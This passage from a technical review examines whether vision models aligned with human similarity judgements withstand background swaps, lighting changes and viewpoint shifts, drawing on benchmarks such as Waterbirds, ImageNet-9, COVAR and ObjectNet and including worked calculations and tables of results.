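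Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

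Silhouettes also occur in ordinary scenes, such as a cat photographed against a bright window, so the study is some evidence of a weakness that could matter under difficult lighting. But a black shape on a plain background lacks colour, texture and shading, and a model could fail on it while coping well with ordinary dusk. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) tests grouping more directly. It uses 68,200 greyscale images of 200 rendered objects to check whether an image's nearest neighbour in the model's representation shows the same object, without using a classifier.

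Researchers disagree about what would close the gap. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, and that more data will not remove it. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) suggests that more data could help. It tested over 1,000 models on objects shown as fragmented outlines, and only models trained on billions of images came near human accuracy. Both could be right if very large datasets help mainly networks of other designs.

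Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, instead trained networks on images that began blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured and gradually became clearer, roughly as a child's vision does. The networks relied more on shape and withstood image damage better. This training used no human judgements of the images, so the result does not support using such judgements, but it supports the idea that human-like vision and robustness can have a common cause. Realistic subject matter alone seems to have less effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a photograph collection designed to reflect the objects people encounter, matched human similarity judgements poorly.

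### Which signals have direct evidence

A direct test compares a model trained with the human signal to an otherwise identical model trained without it, using images that differ from the training images. The spread of human labels has the strongest support from such tests, although only for small images and with test sets that change many things at once. For coarse similarity, models scored higher on BREEDS and ImageNet-A after AligNet training than before it, but without results for the control students, it is unknown how much of the gain came from the human judgements.

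The only direct evidence that maps of informative regions improve robustness is for adversarial changes. There is a plausible argument that they also help when backgrounds change, and that gLocal helps with new members of familiar classes. There is good evidence that close visual comparisons help in other tasks, but the argument that they improve robustness is weak, because training on these judgements rewards a model for attending to colour and layout. Training networks to prefer shape did make them more robust to damaged images, but the variety of the training images is the best explanation.

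## Whether human-aligned models ignore the background

There is no direct evidence that aligning a model with human similarity judgements or maps of informative regions helps when the background changes. Backgrounds are easy to vary, though, since a researcher can cut a bird out of one photograph and paste it into another. Many studies have done this with ordinary vision models and show in some detail how those models depend on an object's surroundings.

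### How training rewards a background shortcut

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and 90% of each kind appear in their usual surroundings.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 450 | 50 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 450 |

One classifier uses only the background and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water, while another uses only the bird and identifies 85% of birds correctly in any setting.

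| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| background only | 90% | 0% |
| bird only | 85% | 85% |

Training minimises the average loss, so it favours the first classifier, which mislabels every waterbird on land.

Training still rewards a classifier for using the background, even when it recognises the bird better. Suppose the bird's own features identify it 95% of the time, independently of the background. A classifier that uses both cues multiplies their odds, which are 19 to 1 for the bird and 9 to 1 for the background. When the cues agree, the odds are 171 to 1 and the classifier is 99.4% confident. When they conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the bird, or 68%. The classifier always follows the bird's features, so its accuracy is 95% in all four groups, whether or not it uses the background. But using the background reduces the average cross-entropy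 loss from 0.20 to 0.12, because it makes the classifier's confidence more accurate. If the bird is small or half hidden and its features give odds of only 4 to 1, the classifier follows the background when the cues conflict.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real version of this example, called Waterbirds, by pasting photographed birds onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the group it classified least accurately.

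The network labelled all the training images correctly, including the 56, so it had probably memorised many of those. When the researchers made memorising harder with a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. They then replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

training objective = minimise, over the network's weights, the maximum over groups g of loss(g)

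With the same penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and average accuracy to 96.6%. The network could evidently recognise the birds on either background, but training on the average loss did little to encourage this. The remedy requires someone to label the background of every training image.

Networks do not seem to be biased toward backgrounds in particular. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reversed the task so that networks had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading cue, and the networks then relied on the bird.

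CLIP shows the same weakness, although it learned from web images rather than from Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water.

Waterbirds may be too easy for some newer models. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it from an evaluation because DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP did not seem to learn the link between bird and background. If so, a good score from a human-aligned version of one of these models would be little evidence that the alignment helped.

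A harder version leaves out every training image in which bird and background disagree. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report the first worst-group accuracy above 90% on it. They use the fact that CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent a scene roughly as a sum,

x ≈ f + g

where f depends on the object in the foreground and g on the background. With synthetic images, they trained representations that respond to f and largely ignore g. They used no human similarity judgements, so human alignment is at least not necessary for this kind of robustness.

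### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Waterbirds has two classes and a deliberately misleading training set. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) instead studied networks trained on ordinary photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, reptile and vehicle, with 450 images in each. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

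In the version called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class. Both versions contain the same objects and the same kinds of cutting errors, so the difference between them isolates the information in the background:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on photographs of the nine broad classes. Preliminary tests supported neither of two possible explanations for the smaller gaps, that ImageNet has more images or that learning its 1,000 narrow classes makes a network rely more on the object.

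Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, still labelled about 40 to 50% of normal images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network classify the image as the background's class. A single insect background made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

An average gap can also hide changes that cancel out. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore matches the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images one by one, so that each pair has the same object in the same place at the same size. It can then measure prediction consistency as well as accuracy.

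### CounterAnimal and COVAR

Cut-out objects can look unnatural. CounterAnimal avoids this by using real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part of the dataset shows animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them in uncommon surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass.

However, different photographs differ in more than background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the images in the easy part and 46.6% in the hard part. To find out why, they divided each image into regions, hid one region at a time, and measured how much the match between the image and the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that most affected the match lay outside the object.

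By this method, the background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy part and 7.3% in the hard part, or errors on about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images, respectively. These errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the two parts. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Differences in pose and size may also have contributed.

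Image generators let researchers control the background more closely. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes how *ImageNet-D* places objects in odd settings, such as plates in a swimming pool. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to build a larger set, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and gave each one 20 new backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens, for a total of 33,000 images.

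CLIP ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.8 points of accuracy compared with the original photographs. The loss varied by class, from little or no decline in three classes to more than 50 points in three others.

The table gives results for several models on the new backgrounds. The last column multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors caused by the background.

| Model | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
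|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-SO | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| ViT-H trained on DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

Accuracy rises by 17 points from the first row to the fourth, but background-driven errors stay at about 7% of images, and confusions between similar objects barely change, at roughly 18 to 21%. Nearly all of the gain comes from fewer errors of other kinds, such as naming something that does not resemble the object. A human-aligned model could improve in the same way, so a higher COVAR accuracy would not by itself show that it ignores backgrounds better.

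For CLIP ViT-B/16, background-driven errors can explain at most 7.5 of the 23.8 points lost. Editing may account for some of the rest, because COVAR compares edited images with untouched photographs and has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. The method may also undercount the background's influence. If a forest normally helps CLIP tell a chimpanzee from another ape, removing the forest can cause a mistake even though CLIP focuses on the animal's face.

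Object size also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues made the objects smaller, CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell to 25.0% and the share of its errors driven by the background rose to 33.9%. This agrees with the odds calculation, in which the background outweighs the object when the evidence from the object is weak.

### People in the wrong scene

Backgrounds mislead models more when the task is to name a person's action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used videos in which a person performing one action appears in the setting of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP and SigLIP2 classified the middle frame of each video as one of 400 actions.

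| Model | Named the person's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 20.0% |

The effect of the background depended on how distinctive the setting was. With the background of a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. With the background of a clarinet video, it never answered "playing clarinet", since people play the clarinet in many places.

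The background explains only part of the low scores for the person's action. CLIP scored only 5.8% on a separate set of mimed actions, which have no matching scene. A single frame often shows too little of a movement to identify it, so these models have weak evidence about what the person is doing. Video language models, which receive several frames, relied less on the background. Larger versions of one such model named the person's action more often than smaller versions did, but named the action the background suggested about as often.

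### Measuring reliance and distance

Two papers from late 2026 measure the influence of the background in finer steps. Mohammad and Younis compared questions about erased objects with questions about unrelated absent objects. They also found evidence that tests on such edited images are informative about real photographs. Among 18 vision-language models, those that relied more on the scene in edited images tended to report absent objects more often in unedited ones (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation barely changed after controlling for each model's general tendency to answer "yes".

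They also found that a model's error on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to its error on objects that the scene suggests (rank correlation −0.15). Models that relied little on the scene did not reliably resist misleading text in the image either. Ordinary accuracy, and even robustness to another cue, would therefore be poor substitutes for testing a human-aligned model on backgrounds directly.

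Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked whether recognition gets steadily worse as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted other objects into a selection of the resulting scenes. To measure how related two classes are, they used the weights u with which trained classifiers score each class:

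distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of uᵢ and uⱼ

They put the values of this distance from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked all classes by their distance from the object it originally contained. If a scene once held a tropical bird, for example, other birds rank as close and household objects as far.

In about 954,000 composite images, accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models tested. The total decline was 9 to 19 points per model and averaged 14.5. It was still 9.9 points after adjusting for the position and size of the objects and the difficulty of each cut-out and scene. CLIP showed the same pattern, so training on captions does not prevent it.

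When the scene contained no object, six representative models still named the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Natural scenes interfered most. Some human-made scenes, such as rooms and roads, had the opposite effect, and objects became easier to recognise as distance increased.

The result is relevant to human alignment because the distances come from how the classifiers themselves organise classes. Distances based on WordNet or on the written class names gave curves of a different shape, and nobody has tested whether human similarity judgements would predict the decline. If a human-aligned model organises classes differently, different backgrounds may mislead it, but it won't necessarily be misled less overall.

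Bersch and colleagues also found errors that better grouping might not correct. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image in small patches. In some of its failures, many patches indicated the right object, but the network gave the object too little weight and answered wrongly. A rule that looked for compact clusters of such patches corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. The researchers tuned the rule on the same images, so its gain of 5.7 points is probably an overestimate.

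### Tests of human-aligned models

No one appears to have published results for AligNet, gLocal, DreamSim or harmonised models on ImageNet-9, Waterbirds, CounterAnimal or COVAR. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested AligNet's robustness mainly on BREEDS and ImageNet-A, neither of which swaps backgrounds.

The closest test of this involves DreamSim, a measure fitted to human judgements of which pictures look alike. In *Are These the Same Apple?*, Kotar, Tian and colleagues (2023) took pairs of similar objects, such as two apples, and photographed each object in four places. Given one of a pair's eight photographs, a model must find another of the same object among the remaining seven. Three of the seven are correct, so guessing gives 43%. The researchers repeated the test with the backgrounds removed.

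| Model | Whole photograph | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 11.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| DINOv1 | 3.8% | 37.8% |
| DINOv2 | 47.3% | 69.0% |

DreamSim scored far below chance on the whole photographs. This means it was systematically choosing the wrong object, probably because it rated the other apple in the same place as more similar than the same apple in a different place. Removing the background raised its score to about chance. DINOv2, which was not trained on human judgements, did much better both with and without the background.

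This is good evidence that fitting a model to human judgements does not guarantee that it ignores the background. It doesn't show that the fitting made the model more sensitive to the background, because the comparison doesn't include the same combination of models before tuning. The task is also stricter than ordinary recognition, where confusing two apples would not be an error. People asked which pictures look more alike might well choose the two taken in the same kitchen.

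*Setting the Stage* (2025) considered using DreamSim to check whether generated images kept the same scene, but found it too sensitive to changes in the foreground. DreamSim's score reflects both foreground and background, as one would expect from training on close visual comparisons. The THINGS judgements instead emphasise differences between categories, as *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes, so the DreamSim result may not carry over to AligNet or gLocal.

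### What human judgements can teach about backgrounds

In the absence of direct tests, there are arguments on both sides about models trained on THINGS. A simplified model shows where they part. Suppose the similarity of two images is

s = w_object × (1 if the objects are of the same kind) + w_background × (1 if the backgrounds match)

In a triplet of images showing a lizard on leaves, a cat on a sofa and a fern among leaves, people pick the fern as the odd one out. The lizard and the cat are both animals, so their similarity is w_object. The lizard and the fern share a background of leaves, so their similarity is w_background. A model can make the same choice as people only if w_object is larger than w_background. Training on many such triplets would teach a model to discount backgrounds, which is how regrouping by category should help.

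Shown a canoe on water, a rowing boat on water and a teapot on a table, people pick the teapot as the odd one out. The similarity of the two boat photographs is w_object + w_background, so raising either weight makes the human answer more probable. Training on this triplet rewards a model for using the water, just as ordinary training rewarded the bird classifier. Whether the judgements weaken the influence of backgrounds overall depends on how often objects of one kind share a setting in the photographs.

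A triplet with a canoe on water, the same canoe on a trailer and a duck on water would separate the two weights for canoes. People would presumably pick the duck as the odd one out, which requires w_object to exceed w_background. The THINGS judgements use only one photograph per object, so none of them compares the same object against different backgrounds.

AligNet's ImageNet triplets partly make up for this, because they show each class in many different places. But if the teacher that labels the triplets treats a photograph of a canoe on a trailer as too similar to photographs of cars, its students learn the same mistake. As noted earlier, AligNet moved photographs of the same kind of thing closer together, while the control did not. This suggests that the teacher often avoids such mistakes, although the finding does not isolate the effect of the background.

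Similarity has no single definition, as Born and colleagues point out, and people may also use the scene when they judge it. Someone shown a surfboard on a beach, a sandcastle and a skateboard could reasonably group the surfboard with the sandcastle. A model trained on this answer would learn to treat the beach as relevant to similarity.

Of the human signals used in alignment, the ClickMe maps used to train harmonised models seemed the most likely, in advance, to help with backgrounds. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people mostly marked the object rather than its context, and favoured the front or the face. However, Fel and colleagues found that harmonising a ViT barely changed how closely its attention (how heavily it weights different patches when gathering information) matched the human maps. The correlation was 0.38 with harmonising and 0.39 without. They suggest that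 the training changes how the network combines information more than which patches it draws on. A harmonised network could therefore still take in the background and use it when the object is unclear.

### Whether a model should ignore the background entirely

People use backgrounds too. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) examined this in ten experiments that varied the amount, content and timing of the surroundings people saw. In *The Effect of Top-Down Attention in Occluded Object Recognition* (2020), participants briefly saw a scene and then a partly hidden object. They recognised the object faster and more accurately when the scene suited it than when it did not. Because the scene came before the object rather than around it, and the object was hard to see, the size of this effect cannot be compared directly with models' drops in performance on ImageNet-9 or COVAR.

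Using the background is often sensible, and ignoring it is better only where the usual associations between objects and backgrounds no longer hold. In the bird example, suppose that fog leaves a bird's own features only 60% reliable while the background still indicates the correct label 90% of the time. A model that ignores the background would label 60% of these birds correctly, and one that follows it would label 90% correctly. If the birds were then placed at random on water and land, following the background would give 50% accuracy and ignoring it would give 60%.

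Experiments show the same trade-off. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on the original photographs fell. When Zhou and colleagues removed the background from an action classifier's input videos, it predicted the background's action in 2% of the swapped videos instead of 23%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos dropped from 50% to 23%. A classifier given both the full video and the cut-out person kept its accuracy on ordinary videos, at 52%, and predicted the background's action slightly less often, in 20% of the swapped videos.

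It is better for a model to use the background when the object is unclear, and rely on the object when it is clear, than to ignore the background completely. In the odds calculation, a classifier that sees a bird with 99% reliable features should still be 92% confident when the background is wrong. Some networks have moved in this direction. Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the least accurate named the right class from the background alone in 15.7% of cases and had a background gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate did so in 20.6% of cases and had a gap of 7.8 points, so it extracted more information from backgrounds but was misled by them less often.

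If people also lose some accuracy when objects appear in the wrong place, a model that copies them faithfully should have a background gap above zero, which makes a human-aligned model harder to score. Bersch and colleagues collected no human answers for their composites, so their results cannot show how much of the 14.5-point decline would also occur in people.

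## Whether human-aligned models withstand changes in lighting, colour and viewpoint

Moving the light source or the camera changes an object's own pixels, unlike pasting it onto a new background, so ignoring the background is not enough to handle these changes. Tests of human-aligned models under such changes are about as scarce as tests on new backgrounds. The main exception is AligNet's score on ImageNet-C, which includes changes in brightness and contrast but not in the position of the light source.

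### What a lighting change does to an image

A simple approximation gives the value of a pixel in each colour channel (red, green and blue):

pixel = reflectance × (general light + lamp brightness × cos θ) + highlight

Reflectance is the share of light the surface reflects, and θ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. In a shadow, the lamp's term is zero. The highlight, the bright spot on a shiny surface, moves when the lamp or the viewer moves.

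Suppose a camera sees two faces of a matt grey box that reflects half the light falling on it. The only light in the room is a lamp of brightness 1, at 30° to the left face and 60° to the right one.

| Lighting | Left face | Right face | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp on the left | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| same lamp, twice as bright | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| original lamp, moved to the right | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.6 |

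Doubling the brightness keeps the box's left face lighter than its right. Moving the lamp reverses that contrast, and in a real room it would also move the box's shadow, adding edges in some places and removing them in others. Brightening every pixel by the same rule can't produce these changes, so a model could pass a brightness test and still fail when the lamp moves.

Coloured light can make objects of different colours look the same. Under an orange lamp with red, green and blue strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, a white mug that reflects 80% of each colour produces pixel values of 0.80, 0.56 and 0.32. An orange mug under white light can produce exactly the same values. A model that ignored the rest of the scene could not tell the two mugs apart.

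*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test set of simulated robot scenes, separately varies the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Most photographic test sets cannot vary these separately because they have no record of where the lights were.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits to existing photographs, including changes in brightness and contrast. The models' representations were generally not robust to these edits, which also lowered accuracy in tasks that used the representations.

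### AligNet and ImageNet-C

Only two of the 15 types of image corruption in ImageNet-C, brightness and contrast, resemble a change in lighting. Three more imitate weather (snow, frost and fog), and the rest are mostly blur, noise and digital artefacts. AligNet's average gain on ImageNet-C was only 1.8 points, and the SigLIP models did slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not expect the method to correct errors caused by image corruption.

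An average over 15 kinds of damage also doesn't show how accuracy changed on each one. A mean gain of 1.8 points could come entirely from better handling of noise and blur, while accuracy on images with changed brightness or contrast stayed the same or fell.

Another of their tests used BAPPS, a dataset in which people judged which of two altered versions of a small image patch looked more like the original. The researchers checked whether the models' first five layers agreed with those judgements. AligNet changed agreement by less than 2 points for every model and type of alteration. Most models improved slightly, but DINOv1 got worse on one of the two groups of alterations. Small changes are expected because AligNet mainly changes later layers. A high score would not show robustness, because a model has to be sensitive to an alteration to match people's judgements of it.

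The comparison with 49 raters gives a better hint about colour. It suggests that the human judgements made the model less sensitive to whether a photograph is in colour or black and white. But orange lamplight changes an image differently from removing its colour, and the raters compared different photographs, not the same scene under two lights.

### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is the usual test that uses real photographs with controlled viewpoints. The researchers paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app specified the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), the object's rotation (one of 50) and the camera angle (from above, at 45 degrees or from the side). The app showed the rotation on an animated box and never displayed an example of the object, to avoid influencing which mug or chair people chose. The researchers kept 50,000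 of the 95,824 photographs, covering 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

On the shared classes, six ImageNet-trained networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. People named the objects in the scenes with about 95% accuracy, but this estimate comes from only seven annotators, and listing the objects in a scene is easier than choosing the one label the researchers had in mind. The annotators' consistent mistakes involved unusual examples of a class or views that hid the object's shape.

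Barbu and colleagues then broke down the results of one network, ResNet-152. Its accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. However, they ranked the conditions separately for each class and then averaged the ranked scores, which produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. For a class with 29% accuracy, the network's average, chance alone would separate the best and worst of four rooms by about 15 points, and the best and worst of three viewpoints by about 10. Chance may not explain the gaps entirely, because accuracy would vary less in classes the network almost always gets wrong, but the breakdown is weak evidence of how much each factor matters. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on the ranking.

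Clutter and small objects explain part of that drop. ObjectNet photographs often contain several objects, while ImageNet photographs usually show one, close up. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of classes shared with ImageNet, and gave networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on whole photographs run through the same code, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the originally published results. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. The networks still did much worse than on ImageNet, and unusual poses and views remain a plausible cause of the rest of the drop.

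ObjectNet does not control lighting. Its photographs presumably include daylight, ceiling lamps and flash, but they are not labelled by lighting, so scores do not measure how a model handles each condition. Barbu and colleagues left control of lighting to future versions.

AligNet has no reported scores on ObjectNet or on ImageNet-V, which tests unusual viewpoints, so it is unknown whether alignment helps a model recognise a chair lying on its side or a teapot seen from above. An ordinary ViT-B scores 20.8% on ObjectNet and 24.2% on ImageNet-V. A CLIP model of the same size scores 45.0% and 39.4%, although it labels fewer ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A student taught by SigLIP might pick up some of this advantage, so researchers would have to compare any gain with the control's.

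### Rendered scenes

With computer graphics, researchers can move a light or camera without changing anything else in the scene. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) used 92 object models in 27 lighting environments, from dark to overexposed. Separate parts of the dataset vary the object's pose, its size, the camera angle and how much another object hides it. No part is devoted to lighting, which is varied to make the other tests more diverse.

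Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, studied lighting directly by rendering about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, all in the same plain material against a constant background. Each scene had one to four lamps, and 11 numbers described each lamp's position, aim, size and colour. The training and test images used the same range of lamp and camera settings.

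The researchers started from an image that a network had labelled correctly and searched nearby camera or lamp settings for one that produced an error. The last column of the table shows accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly labelled images for which the lighting search found no error. This calculation assumes that both figures apply to the same kind of image.

| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light | Correct, with no lighting error found |
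|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% | 44% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% | 60% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% | 20% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% | 31% |

For ResNet18, the errors were on average only 1.8% of the full range away in camera position and 6.5% of the full range away in lighting. The second and third networks were designed to give the same answer when an object shifts within the picture, but changes in three dimensions still caused errors.

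Searching for the worst nearby setting produces much higher error rates than changing the lighting at random would, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary lighting changes cause errors. They do show that a model with a high average score can still fail in many settings close to ones it handles correctly. A test with a few fixed lighting conditions would miss these failures.

The networks' errors also differed from human ones. They were spread across the whole range of camera settings with no clear pattern, whereas people have more trouble with objects seen upside down or from unusual positions. A human-aligned model would ideally fail mainly on the views people find difficult, but training on similarity judgements of single photographs gives it little information about which views those are.

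### Viewpoint in large pretrained models

Models with much broader training also struggle with large changes of viewpoint. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether models could match points on an object between two views. They did well when the camera moved a little, but their performance fell quickly as it moved further. DINOv2 did best, though its score for widely separated views was very low.

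A model that performs well on average can perform much worse on some kinds of object. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), DINOv3 generally came first, but for coat racks and guitar stands it was among the worst models at the most extreme viewpoints. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) studied unstable views using 8,200 household objects, each rendered every 5 degrees around a full circle. It found that these views cause errors in several tasks that use the models' representations. The renderings also vary in lighting and camera height, so the angle may not cause every instability.

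*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares models with people, using about 25,000 answers from more than 300 participants in odd-one-out and matching tasks. According to its title, models reached human-level performance by learning from several views. If this holds more widely, it supports the explanation that robustness comes from the training data, because seeing an object from many sides teaches a model what stays constant far more directly than a judgement about one photograph does.

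### Measuring how far a representation moves

Accuracy shows whether a lighting change caused an error, but not how close it came to causing one. A more sensitive measure compares the movement of the representation with the distance between objects:

movement ratio = distance between two images of one object under different conditions / distance between different objects under the same condition

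The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose a mug in daylight is at (0, 0), a bowl in daylight is at (5, 0), and dusk moves the mug by 3. The ratio of the shift to the daylight distance between the mug and the bowl is 3/5, or 0.6, whichever way the mug moves. If it moves to (3, 0), it is closer to the bowl than to its own daylight position. If it moves to (0, 3), it is 5.8 from the bowl and still closer to its own daylight position.

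The choice of comparison object matters too, particularly for human-aligned models. If alignment increases the distance from the mug to a lizard from 10 to 20 and changes nothing else, the ratio for mug and lizard falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but the ratio for mug and bowl stays at 0.6. The model is then less likely to mistake a dim mug for a lizard, but just as likely to mistake it for a bowl. AligNet's clearest effect was to separate broad categories, so a lower ratio for objects from different categories would not by itself show that the model responds less to light.

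Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, applied measurements of this kind to robots. A world action model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change and to choose a robot's movements. They used 40 clean images from a robot simulator and 1,200 altered versions of the same simulated states, with different lighting, backgrounds, sensor noise or camera positions. Because the objects and the robot were in the same places, any change in the representation came from the altered factor.

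For an image x and its altered version Tx, with h for the representation, they calculated

d = h(Tx) − h(x)

orthogonality = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here P keeps only the part of the movement d that lies along directions in which the clean scenes differ from one another. A score of 0 means that the alteration moves the representation as a change of scene would, as when dusk moves the mug towards the bowl. A score of 1 means that it moves the representation in an unrelated direction, which later training can learn to ignore. If each representation has three numbers and the clean scenes differ only in the first two, a movement of (3, 0, 4) has an orthogonality of 1 − 9/25 = 0.64.

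Chun and colleagues measured this in nine image and video generators, then trained each to control a robot and tested it in the altered scenes. The table covers four of the nine generators.

| Generator | Orthogonality, light | Success, light | Orthogonality, camera | Success, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.63 | 78.2% | 0.67 | 16.4% |
| FLUX.2 with random starting weights | 0.78 | 71.4% | 0.75 | 65.3% |
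| MAGI-1 | 0.68 | 87.4% | 0.81 | 67.9% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.85 | 98.5% | 0.80 | 77.6% |

Averaged over the four kinds of change, orthogonality and success have a correlation of 0.91 across the nine generators. The correlation is 0.82 for camera changes alone and only 0.48 for lighting changes alone. With nine models, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be due to chance. The method is therefore more promising for viewpoint than for lighting, at least in these simulated scenes.

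The scores also depend on the size of the representation. Forty clean images can differ along at most 39 directions, so a random movement in a representation of 3,000 numbers would score about 0.99. Every generator scored well below that, so the alterations partly resembled differences between scenes. But scores from generators with representations of different sizes are harder to compare than they appear in the table.

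Training on the robot tasks also changed how far the representations moved. In the camera experiment, the spread of the clean scenes in the FLUX.2 model, measured in squared distance, grew 13.4-fold, while the movement caused by the camera grew about 2.5- to 2.7-fold. The movement therefore fell to about a fifth of its earlier size relative to the spread, which is the comparison that matters for stability, even though it grew in absolute terms. In the Wan2.2 model, the spread grew 4.4-fold and the movement 3.2- to 5.6-fold, so the relative movement fell little or not at all.

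None of these generators was trained on human similarity judgements, and no one appears to have published such measurements for AligNet. The AligNet distances described earlier do not isolate the effects of lighting or viewpoint.

### Direct remedies

The most direct way to prepare a model for new lighting is to train it under many kinds of light. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this using a "human-like visual diet", their term for images that show objects in their surroundings and under varied conditions, as a child would see them. They rebuilt 1,288 real rooms as computer models and rendered them with five sets of lighting conditions, five sets of surface materials and five ranges of camera height. The lighting sets differed in outdoor light and lamp colour.

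For each factor, a ResNet18 was trained on images from one to four of the five sets and tested on the fifth. The number of training images stayed the same, so any improvement came from training on more varied images.

| Factor | Trained on one set | Trained on four sets | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighting | 85% | 94% | 60% |
| material | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 27% |

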